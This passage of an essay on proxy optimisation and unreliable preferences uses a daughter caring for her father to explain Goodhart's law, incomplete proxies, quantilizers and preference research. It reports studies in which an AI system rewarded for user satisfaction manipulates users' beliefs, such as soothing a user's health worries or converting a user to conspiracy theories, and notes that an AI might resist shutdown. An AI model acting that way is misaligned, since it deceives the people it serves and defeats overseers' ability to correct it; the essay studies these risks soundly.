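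*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak version of the law, in which pursuing a measure further is useless, from a strong version, in which it does harm. In one of the paper's cases, the true value lies between 0 and 1 and the errors in the measure follow a power law, a distribution with very heavy tails. As the decider becomes more selective, the expected true value rises, then drops sharply, and ends up where it would have been without any selection. The paper gives a rough guide to how selective a decider can safely be when errors are heavy-tailed. If the measure has a correlation of 0.9 with the goal, which most people would consider excellent, selecting more narrowly than the top 49% of options can be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.99, the limit is the top 14%. To pick safely from the top 1%, the decider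 needs a correlation of 0.99995.

Following stated wishes can turn out worse than choosing at random if the largest errors in those wishes attach to the worst options. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of true value, but have heavier tails where the true value is lower. The expected true value of the chosen option then falls without limit as the decider becomes more selective. Tomas's opinions about soup are never far wrong, but he can be badly wrong about a roofing contract, because a salesman with a bad contract has more reason to exaggerate its merits than one with a good contract. If his daughter Ana acts on whatever excites him most, she will end up buying a bad contract.

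Errors can also grow because the decider's choices affect later reports. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommendation system whose user has a fixed underlying taste. After each item, the user says whether the next one should have more or less of some quality, but the answers drift towards whatever the user has already seen. The designers use a test to choose among versions of the system. The test models the user's taste correctly but underestimates the drift. Across 100,000 randomly drawn versions, test scores had a 0.8 correlation with the user's true satisfaction. Yet the version with the highest test score, 61,099, had a true satisfaction score of 986, compared with 56,539 for the best version. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this suggestive, not compelling, evidence about real systems.

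The mathematics gives Ana a reason to treat moderate and extreme enthusiasm differently. If Tomas mildly prefers one carer to another, she can usually go along with it. If he says a new arrangement will change his life, or she thinks so herself, she should find out where the idea came from before acting on it.

### What a wish leaves out

So far the trouble has come from errors in what Tomas says, but a wish can also be accurate and still incomplete. When Tomas says he wants to be at home, he may be right that more time at home would be good for him, but not have mentioned the other things that are good for him too.

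*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this with a person who gives instructions to a robot, though the model fits any decider. It describes the state of the world by a list of features, such as time at home, company, privacy and decent food. More of any feature is better for the person but uses up limited resources. No feature can fall below its minimum. How good a state is for the person depends on all the features, but the decider maximises a proxy that depends on only some of them.

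Their first theorem is that if the decider's efforts settle on a final state, every unmentioned feature is at its minimum there. To prove this, suppose Ana has given her father as much time at home as she can, and he still has some company above the minimum. She could cut his company slightly and use the money and effort saved to give him slightly more time at home, so she had not given him as much as she could. The same reasoning applies to privacy, food and everything else he left out. Ana only has to treat these things as worth nothing compared with another minute at home, even if she has nothing against them.

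Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but instruct the system to maximise only two of the four. The total value of all four rises at first, levels off and then falls, and it eventually falls whichever two they pick. Experiments on language models, such as those in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), have produced curves of the same general shape.

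Two of the theorem's assumptions often fail in families. One is that all the features compete for the same resources. If Tomas's friends come to his house for cards, more time at home may bring more company without extra effort, and Ana has no reason to cut one to increase the other. They begin to compete only when she is so worried about flu or falls that she treats visitors as a threat to his staying there. The other assumption is that the proxy can always go higher. Ana can completely satisfy the wish "I want to be in my own bed by ten" and then turn to other things, but "I want to be at home as much as possible" has no such stopping point. A decider who treats the first wish as if it were the second makes it more dangerous to pursue.

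### Time at home against company

The theorem describes where single-minded pursuit ends, but not whether it leaves the person worse off than at the start. *Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) examines this with a two-feature example. Let x be Tomas's time at home and y the company he has, in suitable units, and let his good be x + y. Neither x nor y can fall below 0, and Ana's resources limit her to combinations for which 2^x + 2^y is at most 20. Each extra unit of either feature therefore uses twice as many resources as the one before. For example, raising x from 1 to 2 uses 2 units of resources, and raising it from 3 to 4 uses 8.

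Since the two features are equally valuable and take the same resources to provide, Ana does best by providing them equally. Then 2^x = 2^y = 10, so x and y are both about 3.32 and the total is about 6.64. If she maximises x alone, she cuts y to 0, which still uses 1 unit of resources because 2^0 = 1. That leaves 19 for x, so x and the total are both about 4.25.

Suppose Tomas starts at (3, 3), a total of 6, with some resources to spare, and Ana cuts his company only when she has to.

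| Stage | Time at home (x) | Company (y) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| Spare resources used up | 3.58 | 3.00 | 6.58 |
| Company cut to 2 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| Company cut to 1 | 4.17 | 1.00 | 5.17 |
| Company cut to 0 | 4.25 | 0.00 | 4.25 |

At first Ana only helps her father. By the time she runs out of spare resources, he is nearly as well off as he could be. After that, he loses more in company than he gains from each increase in his time at home, and the exchange gets steadily worse. He loses a whole unit of company for the last 0.08 of a unit at home. Throughout, Ana can truthfully say that she is giving him more of what he asked for.

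If Tomas starts at (2, 2), however, his total is 4, and the same single-minded pursuit leaves him slightly better off at 4.25. He was doing so badly that even a very unbalanced life is an improvement, though he would have done much better if Ana had stopped at (4, 2), where the total is 6. All else equal, pursuing one wish to the limit is more dangerous for someone whose life is already going fairly well.

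### When is the end worse than the beginning?

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell wanted a general condition under which pursuing an incomplete proxy must turn out badly, and proposed one that Neth calls Compactness. Here u(s) is how good state s is for the person, and c(s) ≤ 0 means that s is within the available resources. In the example, c(s) is 2^x + 2^y − 20. Compactness requires that, for every number r, the set of states with u(s) ≥ r and c(s) ≤ 0 is compact, which means closed and bounded when states are described by lists of numbers. Roughly, going far enough in any direction leads to a state that either exceeds the available resources or is worse than r. The definition does not include the minimums on the features.

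They prove that Compactness holds exactly when pursuing any incomplete proxy can push the person's good below any given level, provided that an unmentioned feature can fall low enough. Neth's example satisfies the condition. If Tomas's company could fall to −10 (for example, because relatives visited only to shout at him), maximising his time at home would lower the total to about −5.7, worse than either starting point.

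Neth has two objections. The first is that the theorem concerns what would happen if the minimums were low, and they may not be. With company unable to fall below 0, Tomas's good rises from 4 to 4.25 when he starts at (2, 2), although Compactness holds, so the condition is too weak to guarantee harm. The second is that the condition is too strong, because it rules out any measure of the person's good that has a lower limit. Suppose we measure Tomas's good as 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)), which ranks all the states exactly as x + y does but always lies between 0 and 1. Compactness now fails, although the best state is still about (3.32, 3.32) and maximising x still takes him to the same corner. A condition for harm should not depend on which of these measures we use. There may well be a limit to how badly his life can go, and pursuing his wish too hard could still harm him.

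Neth proposes two replacements. Let S be the set of affordable states that meet the minimums, s₀ the starting state, k(s) the amount of feature k in state s, and b(k) the minimum amount of that feature.

Minimal Balance is the condition that, for every s in S that maximises u, k(s) > b(k) for some unmentioned feature k. That is, every best possible state has more than the minimum of at least one feature that the proxy leaves out. Together with the first theorem, this implies that maximising the proxy never leads to a best possible state. Neth defends the condition by imagining the features as parties bargaining over a fixed budget. A fair settlement would give something to at least one of the parties absent from the negotiation.

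Actual Balance holds if, for some feature k that the proxy leaves out, k(s₀) > b(k), and u(s₀) > u(s) for every s in S with k(s) = b(k). This means the person now has more than the minimum of k, and would be worse off than now in any state that cut k to the minimum, whatever they got in exchange. If this condition holds, maximising the proxy eventually leaves the person worse off than doing nothing.

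In the example, Minimal Balance holds from either starting point, because the best state includes plenty of company. Actual Balance holds at (3, 3), since no state without company is worth more than 4.25 and Tomas already has 6. It fails at (2, 2), where he has only 4. The two conditions give the right answer in both cases, and they still do if we measure his good on the scale from 0 to 1. They also assume less than Compactness, which matters to readers who doubt that a person's good has a single true measure. Minimal Balance requires only that some states are best, and Actual Balance requires only that states can be better or worse than one another.

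Either condition can fail for a particular person. If Tomas were a recluse, for whom an hour at home was worth far more than an hour of company and required no more resources, the best outcome for him might include no company at all, and Ana could pursue his wish as far as she liked. So she needs some evidence that her father is not like that before she relies on Neth's argument to hold back. The card games are fairly good evidence. If she had never known him to enjoy anybody's company, she might be counting company among his interests only because it is part of her own idea of a good life.

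Neth also suggests two ways to measure the loss from using a proxy. The ideal loss is the value of the best state minus the value of the state that maximises the proxy, here 6.64 − 4.25, or about 2.4. Finding out everything that matters to Ana's father would be worthwhile if the process, through tiring conversations for instance, made him worse off by less than 2.4. The actual loss is the value of the starting point minus the value of the proxy's final state. It is 1.75 for a start at (3, 3) and −0.25, a gain for him, for a start at (2, 2).

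The theorem concerns the long run. It doesn't establish how quickly the unmentioned features decline, and a decider with limited time and money may never get near the end of the process. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, reach a similar conclusion about AI systems. Under their conditions, a system that pursues a fixed and imperfect objective about outcomes does no great harm if it acts simply or at random, and becomes catastrophic only when it is extremely capable. Ana's limited competence likewise gives her father some protection from harm.

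### Changing the proxy, adding proxies and stopping

If one proxy eventually fails, the decider could switch to another. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show how this could work using the sensitivity of each feature, which is roughly how much the person gains from spending a little more of the available resources on it. At (4, 2), another unit of resources gives Tomas four times as much company as time at home, so Ana should stop pursuing time at home and pursue company for a while. If she keeps choosing the features with the highest and lowest sensitivity as her proxy, trades one against the other, and holds all other features constant, she will eventually reach the best state.

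Neth objects that anyone who could follow this procedure would not need a proxy. The decider has to be able to measure every feature, since any of them may be the one to focus on next. She also has to know how much each feature contributes to the person's good, which means measuring that good itself, and she has to hold the remaining features constant, including those she can't measure. The proof also relies on Compactness. These are serious objections to applying the theorem exactly, but they are less serious for Ana, who can ask her father what he misses most. His answer is a rough but potentially useful estimate of which feature has the highest sensitivity.

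Holding other things constant can achieve much of the gain without any switching. If Ana starts at (3, 3) and refuses to reduce the company her father has, she can raise his time at home to at most 3.58, for a total of 6.58 against a possible 6.64. But she can protect his company only if she has thought of it. If Tomas loses something neither of them has ever named, such as the half-hour in the morning when nobody is looking after him, she will not notice that she is taking it away.

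Using several proxies at once has the same problem. Ana might track her father's time at home, his visitors and his weight. Tracking all three is better than tracking one, and Neth accepts that machine-learning researchers use sets of proxies with some success. But the first theorem still applies to anything missing from the set, and pursuing each new proxy can cause new problems. If Ana aimed for a set number of visitors, for example, she could fill the house with volunteers Tomas doesn't like.

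Even a proxy that includes every feature may not be safe. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) ask how closely an AI system's values must match human values to rule out a catastrophe, by which they mean that optimising the system's values takes human value to its lowest possible level. In their simplest model, which has finitely many states and none that people regard as perfect, a single disagreement can cause a catastrophe. They imagine a railway junction with four settings. People value three of them at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, which makes two trains collide, at 0. A system that agrees about the first three but values the collision at 1 will choose the collision, even though it is right about three-quarters of the settings. The result doesn't show that a typical small mistake would do this, but it does show that a decider can't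 infer from a high rate of agreement with the person that it is safe to maximise the proxy.

The remaining remedy is to pursue the best available proxy and stop when things start to get worse. Ana would need to know only whether her father's life is getting better or worse, not by how much or why. Starting from (3, 3), she would stop soon after reaching (3.58, 3), having done nearly all the good she could for him. Neth calls this "chill optimisation" and thinks it is a plausible approach to public policy, though it may not reach the best state, or even improve on the starting point if the decline begins at once.

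It can be hard to tell that things are getting worse. Losing the card games may do Tomas no visible harm until months later. If his mood drops in November, the cause could be missing his friends, a new tablet or the dark evenings, so Ana might reverse a good decision or persist with a bad one. Neth also points out that a decider may not be free to stop. Officials can have legal or institutional reasons to keep pursuing a failing target, and an AI system might resist being switched off. Relatives are better placed in both respects. They see the person often and are free to drop a plan that isn't working, though reluctance to admit failure may keep them from doing so.

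### Trying less hard on purpose

A decider who doesn't trust herself to notice the decline can limit in advance how hard she will pursue the proxy. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), designed a decision rule for AI systems on this principle, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises the rule. An AI that follows it, called a quantilizer, starts from a set of ordinary options, weighted by how likely a human would be to choose them. It ranks them by the proxy and then chooses at random from the top fraction q, which is the top 10% when q = 0.1.

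This rule limits the damage even if nobody knows what the proxy leaves out. Picking from the top fraction q makes any given option at most 1/q times as likely as it was under ordinary behaviour. Expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times its ordinary level, or ten times for q = 0.1 and a hundred times for q = 0.01. Suppose one of 100 equally common care arrangements would do Tomas 100 units of hidden harm and the rest would do none. If Ana chooses at random, the expected harm is 1 unit. If the harmful arrangement looks best, maximising does him 100 units of harm, while choosing at random from the ten that look best gives an expected harm of 10.

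In the earlier case of 100 arrangements and normal errors, where maximising did no damage, quantilizing by choosing at random from the top ten would lower the expected true value from 1.77 to about 1.2. That loss is worth accepting for the protection only if there is a real chance of large errors or hidden harms, so Ana would not quantilize when choosing among soups.

How well the rule works also depends heavily on the set of ordinary options, as MIRI acknowledges. If Ana bases hers on what other families do, and most families in her position leave their parents alone in front of a television, the rule only keeps the expected harm within ten times a level that was already bad. MIRI adds that quantilizers do badly in repeated games and when ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad results. A guarantee about one choice may therefore not hold for a year of daily choices.

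A simpler limit is to aim for enough. *Aspiration-based, non-maximizing AI agent designs* describes a research project on systems that try to meet a goal set by constraints, without maximising anything. Ana could decide that three units of time at home are enough for her father. In Neth's example, this uses 8 of her 20 units of resources, and the remaining 12 would provide 3.58 units of company. The target has to be modest, because Kwa and colleagues' proof about heavy-tailed errors also covers a decider who accepts any option above a threshold, and a very high threshold brings back the problem. Even with a modest target, Ana still has to work out that her father would like the remaining resources spent on company, or he has to tell her.

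## Ways in which a stated preference can be unreliable

Even when Tomas tells Ana plainly what he would like, his answer can mislead her. In the arithmetic of the hundred care arrangements, his report was a true value plus an error, R = V + E, with no account of where the error comes from. One source is false belief, as with the man who ran for a bus into the path of a truck. But Tomas's answer may also depend on how Ana words the question, or he may have limited his wishes to what he can get. Ana may have caused the wish herself. He may want something that he won't enjoy having, or he may not have a preference yet. Only some of these problems fit the error term E, so Ana needs different precautions for each.

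### Preferences that depend on the question

Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990), in *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect*, randomly assigned 77 students to three groups. Sellers received a coffee mug and said whether they would sell it at each of a series of prices up to $9.25. Choosers received nothing and said whether they would rather have a mug or the cash at each of the same amounts. Both groups would end up with either a mug or money, but the median valuation was $7.12 for sellers and $3.12 for choosers. The third group said what they would pay for a mug, and their median was $2.87. Because this is so close to the choosers' figure, reluctance to spend money can't explain much of the gap, which came mainly from sellers' dislike of giving up a mug they already had.

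Confusion about the procedure is also an unlikely explanation. In related experiments, students traded tokens with a fixed cash value at close to the predicted rate, and the gap between buyers' and sellers' prices for mugs persisted over four rounds of trading.

Holding a mug for a few minutes hardly seems a good reason to value it more than twice as highly. But as Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) point out in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, the difference doesn't show whether the $7.12 valuation by people with a mug is too high or the $3.12 valuation by people without one is too low.

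The time of day when people are asked can affect their answer as much as the wording of the question. In *Predicting Hunger*, Read and van Leeuwen (1998) offered 200 employees in Amsterdam a free snack for the following week, with a choice of fruit, chocolate, crisps or nuts. Some chose just after lunch and others in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier. The researchers also varied when the snack would arrive. The table gives the share who chose fruit.

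| | Chose after lunch | Chose in the late afternoon |
|---|---|---|
| Snack due after lunch | 74% | 56% |
| Snack due in the late afternoon | 44% | 22% |

The difference between the rows makes sense, because people who expect to be hungry may want something more filling. The difference between the columns is harder to defend, because being hungry today doesn't affect how hungry someone will be at a given hour next week. Infante and colleagues observe that here too, the inconsistency doesn't show whether the apple or the chocolate is better.

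When the researchers brought the snacks, they let everyone choose again. Depending on the group, between 62% and 82% of those who had picked fruit now took something unhealthy, and hardly anyone switched the other way. Read and van Leeuwen doubt that people had failed to predict their own appetites, because even those who were equally hungry both times switched. They suggest that people give extra weight to whatever is immediate. Suppose fruit brings a benefit of 25 at once and 200 later, chocolate brings 100 at once and 100 later, and people halve the value of any benefit that isn't immediate. With the snacks in front of them, they value fruit at 25 + 100 = 125 and chocolate at 100 + 50 = 150. A week ahead they halve everything, valuing fruit at 112.5 and chocolate at 100, so their preference reverses even if they are right about the benefits of both snacks.

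Pain, fear and illness can change what people say they want, and so can the way a doctor describes the options. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites the classic finding that people like a treatment better when they hear how many patients survive it than when they hear how many die, even though the odds are the same.

Ana could ask Tomas whether he would give up his house for a room in the care home near her, and also which of the two he would pick if he were choosing from scratch. If he picks the house with both wordings, on several days and at different hours, she can rule out the wording and the hour as the explanation. If his answer changes with the wording, she can infer that his preference, if he has one, is weaker than the effect of the wording. In the mug experiment, the typical student would have turned down $2 and accepted $8 under either description, and the description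 mattered only for offers in between.

Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler imagine a cafeteria whose customers tend to take whatever is at the front of the counter. They write, in a passage that Infante and colleagues quote, that the customers' true preferences "do not formally exist". If that is right, the manager can't simply defer to the customers, since she has to put something at the front.

### Preferences that adjust to what is available

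In a fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster, in *Sour Grapes* (1983), used the fable to introduce adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting to limited options. Elster held that people make this adjustment without noticing. He contrasted it with deliberately learning to want what one can have, as the Stoics recommended, and with learning from experience. Someone who has tried both town and country and settled on the country will probably still prefer it when a flat in town becomes available, whereas the fox would change its mind about the grapes as soon as it could reach them.

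The economist Amartya Sen applied a similar idea to poverty, citing a health survey from near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers described their health as poor or indifferent, but only 2.5% of the widows did, although widows were among the most deprived people in the region. An official who assigned doctors according to these answers would have sent nearly all of them to the men.

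Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), describes women in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh who were badly malnourished and had no reliable clean water. They didn't regard their conditions as unhealthy until a government programme encouraged them to think about what they were entitled to. Then they began to demand clean water and electricity from local officials. Anyone who measured their welfare by their satisfaction would have concluded that the programme had harmed them.

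A decider can still learn from people whose preferences may be adaptive, because their complaints are more informative than their contentment. Suppose that 90% of people in good conditions say they are content and that, because of adaptation, 80% of people in bad conditions say so too. If a decider starts out thinking that good and bad conditions are equally likely, hearing that someone is content should raise her estimate of the chance of good conditions from 50% to only 53%. Hearing a complaint instead should raise her estimate of the chance of bad conditions to 67%.

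A decider can also abuse the idea of adaptive preferences by applying the label to any preference she dislikes. The philosopher Serene Khader, in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), warns against treating deprived people as if they were incapable of deciding for themselves. A woman who serves her husband and sons first and eats what is left may know that she is hungry. She may also have judged, correctly, that her place in the household depends on serving them first. If so, her reasoning is sound, and her choice shows how poor her options are.

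Khader counts a preference as inappropriately adaptive if it is inconsistent with a basic level of flourishing, the person formed it in conditions that were bad for flourishing, and they would probably give it up after reflection and in better conditions. The definition relies on some view of what flourishing is, but a decider can test the last part by improving the person's options and asking them again.

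Suppose Tomas stopped going to his bowls club when the bus route closed, and now says he never much cared for it. Ana shouldn't take his word for it or sign him up again, but she can offer him a lift. If he goes a few times and then says he would rather stay at home, she has much better evidence of what he wants.

### Preferences the decider has caused

A decider who judges her success by a person's satisfaction can improve her results either by giving the person what they want or by getting them to want what she is already giving them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. The assistant was rewarded in training for her later satisfaction, and it soothes her worries about her health because that satisfies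 her more than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating fast food without guilt and is truly satisfied, though this would have horrified her when she made the request.

In their formal model, the value of an action depends on θ, the person's state of mind, which the action can change. Suppose the decider's score for each step comes from the person's state of mind at that step. Over H steps, the total is

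R_θ₀(a₀) + R_θ₁(a₁) + … + R_θ_{H−1}(a_{H−1}),

where a_t is the action at step t and θ_t is the person's state of mind at that step. In one example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob dislikes them at first, so showing him one scores −100. It also turns him into a believer, and he rates each later one at +100. The running total is −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three. A system that plans three or more steps ahead therefore gets its highest score by converting him.

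Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a simplified case in which a person has two possible states of mind, only the system's action can move them from the first to the second, and the change is permanent. If the best long-run average score after the change is higher than the best without it, then every optimal plan over a long enough period changes the person. This is because any score the system loses by persuading the person is lost only once, while the extra satisfaction continues indefinitely.

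Scoring everything by the person's initial preferences doesn't solve the problem. If Bob is already a believer when the system starts, it will work to keep him one, even if he begins to have doubts. In another example, adapted from Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system serving his initial ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there. Shorter planning periods rule out slow persuasion but can encourage clickbait, which gets clicks immediately and loses the user's trust only later. A stricter rule allows only plans that every version of the person would prefer to being left alone. Under that rule, the system could only leave Bob alone.

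The paper compares eight ways of scoring and finds that each either risks rewarding unwanted influence or is too cautious to be of much use. It also points out that the influence can look desirable in a different story with the same mathematics. The numbers in Bob's case would also fit a teacher who makes a reluctant child practise the piano until she loves it. So a decider can't tell from the pattern of satisfaction alone whether she has manipulated or educated someone.

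Ana has spent the winter telling Tomas that his card-playing friends bring germs into the house. If he says in spring that he doesn't miss them, she can't count this as approval of her decision to stop the games. She should give more weight to what he said in the autumn, or to what he tells a neighbour when she isn't there. His later approval is better evidence if he agreed to the influence in advance. For example, if he asked her to nag him about his exercises and thanks her in spring, she can reasonably believe him.

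### Wanting without liking

Suppose Tomas asks for scratch cards every morning, but scratches them without much interest and shrugs if Ana asks whether he enjoyed them. Psychologists distinguish liking something (the pleasure of having it) from wanting it (the motivation to get it). Robinson and Berridge (2024) argue in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* that the brain chemical dopamine drives wanting but does not produce the pleasure of liking.

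Much of the evidence that wanting something is separate from liking it comes from rats. When researchers destroyed 98–99% of the dopamine in the relevant parts of rats' brains, the rats stopped eating and drinking of their own accord. But the rats still showed the normal facial signs of pleasure, such as licking their lips, when a sweet solution was put into their mouths. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue food harder without any sign that they liked it more. People with Parkinson's disease, which also depletes dopamine, give normal ratings to chocolate and vanilla milkshakes, even when they are too apathetic to seek them out.

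People can want something without knowing it. In one experiment, cocaine users could press one button for saline or another for a dose of cocaine too small to feel. They said that both buttons were worthless and often insisted that they were pressing them equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more.

Robinson and Berridge's theory is that repeated drug use makes the dopamine system of susceptible people overreact to anything associated with the drug. The urge to take the drug can then grow while the pleasure stays the same or declines, and the overreaction can last for months or years. An older theory holds that addicts take drugs mainly to escape the distress of withdrawal. Robinson and Berridge accept that many do, but point out that people often relapse long after withdrawal has ended. The older theory may still fit Tomas's sleeping pill, since he dreads a night without it.

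It is less clear how often wanting and liking separate in people who aren't addicted. According to *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, how much people want something normally follows its reward value, and the exceptions often involve artificial interference with dopamine, as in addiction to cocaine or amphetamine. But *Lusting while loathing* (2010) reports a separation in an ordinary setting. People who failed to win a prize were willing to pay more for it than people who won it, yet were more likely to trade it away once they got it. Researchers have since looked for the same pattern in people who talk regularly to an AI designed to seek a relationship with them.

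*Wanting, liking, and preference construction* proposes that wanting and liking can differ even within a single context, so asking at a better time of day won't necessarily help. When Tomas says he wants scratch cards, Ana can infer that he will go to some trouble to get them. To find out whether he enjoys them, she should watch him with the cards and ask him afterwards. But something he wants without enjoying isn't necessarily bad for him. He may want to go to an old friend's funeral, for example, and have excellent reasons.

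People can also want something without liking it, which can make what they say more reliable than what they do. This may be true of a smoker who thinks she would be better off stopping but lights another cigarette.

### Preferences that have not formed yet

Suppose Tomas has agreed to consider a care home, and Ana asks what sort he would like. He can say at once that he wants a room on the ground floor. He won't know whether he prefers one big dining room or several small ones until he has eaten in both. He has never thought about whether the home should provide nursing care, because nobody has told him that he might have to move again if he became seriously ill in a home without it.

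These examples match a classification that economists use for product features. Buyers can judge search features without help, experience features only from examples, and credence features only with some specialist knowledge. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) uses this classification in CoPref, a model of how people form preferences while talking to an AI agent. In the model, users start with preferences on only a few of the features that matter for a choice. A question from the agent can help them form a preference on a search feature, but the agent has to show examples for an experience feature and give an explanation for a credence feature.

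Researchers tested the model by asking 25 people about ten features of a sweater. Every participant needed an example or an explanation for at least one feature. They went on to state a preference 85% of the time after asking for examples and 75% of the time after explanations. This supports the claim that questions alone are often not enough to elicit a preference. But the researchers counted any written answer as a preference, so some participants may only have been polite.

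CoShop, a benchmark based on the model, tests AI agents with simulated shoppers looking for clothes, films and books. The agent talks to a shopper for up to five turns, searches a catalogue and recommends five items. It succeeds if the shopper picks the right one. The best scores were 56% on clothes, by GPT-5.2, 46% on films and 20% on books. The agents had little trouble searching. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 94.3% when it had the shopper's full preferences from the start, but 27.6% when it had to help the shopper form them. AI companies have since released stronger models, so these scores probably understate what agents can now do.

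The agents asked plenty of questions but almost never explained a technical feature, and a fifth of GPT-5.2's questions were about things the shopper had already made clear. Replacing the agents' descriptions of items with complete ones raised GPT-4.1 mini's average score from 36% to 46%. *AcCoRD* (2026), a benchmark for shopping and travel, found a similar weakness. Some of its simulated users form a preference only when the agent mentions something new, such as running shoes with a carbon-fibre plate. Agents handled these preferences much worse than preferences the user already had but hadn't mentioned. The best of the five models satisfied all of a user's preferences less than 30% of the time.

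CoPref is short for "co-constructed preferences", but each of its simulated shoppers has a hidden target item that settles in advance what they would prefer on every feature. The agent therefore helps to uncover a preference more than to form one. Saracay and colleagues also assume that preferences never change once formed, though they acknowledge that real ones may be less stable. Tomas may have no hidden preference to uncover. Whether he comes to prefer small dining rooms could depend on which home he visits first and who happens to sit next to him.

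Ana can rely on what Tomas says about features he has considered, such as being on the ground floor, but she shouldn't take his silence about nursing care as indifference. If he says "I don't mind" about something he has never come across, she has learnt only that she needs to tell him more about it.

### Does it help to ask again?

Asking Tomas again on other days reduces random error. If the wording and the hour vary by chance, and raise his ratings as often as they lower them, context-dependence works much like E in the earlier arithmetic. If the random error in a single rating has a standard deviation of 1, the error in the average of 25 independent ratings has a standard deviation of 0.2. But Ana can turn the random error into a bias by always asking at the hour when he is most likely to agree with her. And if Sunstein and Thaler's point about the cafeteria also applies to Tomas, the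 average depends as much on how Ana asks as on what he wants.

Adaptive preferences and wanting without liking produce systematic bias, which asking repeatedly does little to correct. Suppose Tomas overstates his contentment by 2 every time, in addition to the random error. The typical size of the total error (its root mean square) is √(4 + 1) ≈ 2.24 for one rating and √(4 + 0.04) ≈ 2.01 for the average of 25. If the bias were equal for every option, his ratings would still put the options in the right order, but Ana can't count on that, because adaptation favours what he already has and wanting favours whatever tempts him. She needs other kinds of evidence, such as whether he accepts the lift to the bowls club or how he seems after playing the scratch cards.

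If Ana caused the preference, asking again can make the error worse, because every conversation is another chance to persuade him. If he has no preference yet, he has nothing to report. He may still give the same answer every time, but only because he remembers what he said before. In that case, Ana should take him to see some care homes before she asks again. The visits will also influence him, so she should include at least one home she doesn't like.

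## Correcting preferences for ignorance and error

Tomas refuses to consider a care home because he pictures his mother's ward. His informed preference is what he would want if Ana could correct that one mistake and leave everything else about him unchanged. By following that preference instead of his stated one, Ana would seem to avoid the usual faults of acting on a misunderstanding and substituting her own tastes for her father's. But Ana can't ask a better-informed Tomas what he wants, so somebody has to work it out.

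### Lonnie's glass of milk

In *Moral Realism*, Railton (1986) imagines giving a person, A, unlimited powers of reasoning and imagination, along with complete knowledge of his own body, mind, history and circumstances. Philosophers call the resulting person, A+, an ideal adviser. On Railton's account, what is good for A is, roughly, what A+ would want himself to want if he were about to be in A's position.

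In Railton's example, Lonnie is travelling abroad, feels ill and craves a tall glass of milk. He is dehydrated, though he can't tell, and milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, a fully informed version of Lonnie, knows this. He also knows that Lonnie would dislike drinking clear fluids but that they would quickly help him, even with his homesickness, so he would want Lonnie to want them. Tad, a traveller in the same condition, wants clear fluids, drinks them and soon feels better. Both men did what they wanted, but Tad's wants matched his interests better.

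The adviser starts from the person's own desires, so his advice need not be respectable. Railton accepts that some people may be made so that they can't flourish without rather unappetising things. Ana therefore can't rule out scratch cards just because she finds them vulgar.

The philosopher David Enoch asks why information should matter to someone who thinks that a person's good depends on their desires. We check a watch's battery because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the time were whatever the watch showed, a flat battery wouldn't be a defect. Enoch suspects that people who correct desires secretly believe in a good that is independent of desire. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) replies that the correction is to the person's understanding of the options. Ice-cream tasters clean their palates between flavours so that they know what each one is like, although there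 is no right answer beyond what they enjoy. A desire based on a false picture is not quite a desire for the thing itself. Tomas is averse to a ward of twenty beds, and the home near Ana isn't one. This is a good reason to correct his picture of the home, but it doesn't entitle Ana to improve his tastes.

### Advice instead of imitation

The simpler rule of giving A whatever A+ would want for himself fails because the two can need different things. Railton points out that A+, who already knows everything, presumably wants no more information, while A may badly need some. Similarly, the real Tomas needs a pill box and enjoys detective novels, but he would have no use for the box if he remembered everything and would not bother with the novels if he knew how they all ended. This mistake is an instance of the conditional fallacy, which is defining someone's good by what they would want under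 a condition that removes the facts that make something good for them.

Asking for advice avoids the problem in the simplest cases, because the adviser can see that Tomas forgets his tablets and that he doesn't know who the murderer is. Fumagalli notes that even leading critics of ideal advisers regard this as an improvement. It may not remove the problem entirely, though. Railton concedes that A+ may be psychologically unable to set aside the desires he has in his own situation. Someone used to knowing everything might be so horrified by Tomas's confused evenings that his advice expressed his horror more than any concern for Tomas.

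Railton treats this as a problem of measurement, like the way asking people about their preferences tends to change them. On his view, clear fluids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body, his tastes and what is available. The adviser's wishes only respond to those facts and don't make anything good for anyone. So if the idealisation has disturbed the adviser's judgment, we can discount that judgment. This is a fair reply, but it makes the adviser less useful as a test, because we need some other way to tell when he has gone wrong.

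A decider can also commit the conditional fallacy in practice. Suppose Ana is planning a surprise party for her father's birthday. If she tells him about it to find out whether he would want it, the party will no longer be a surprise.

### One person and every possible life

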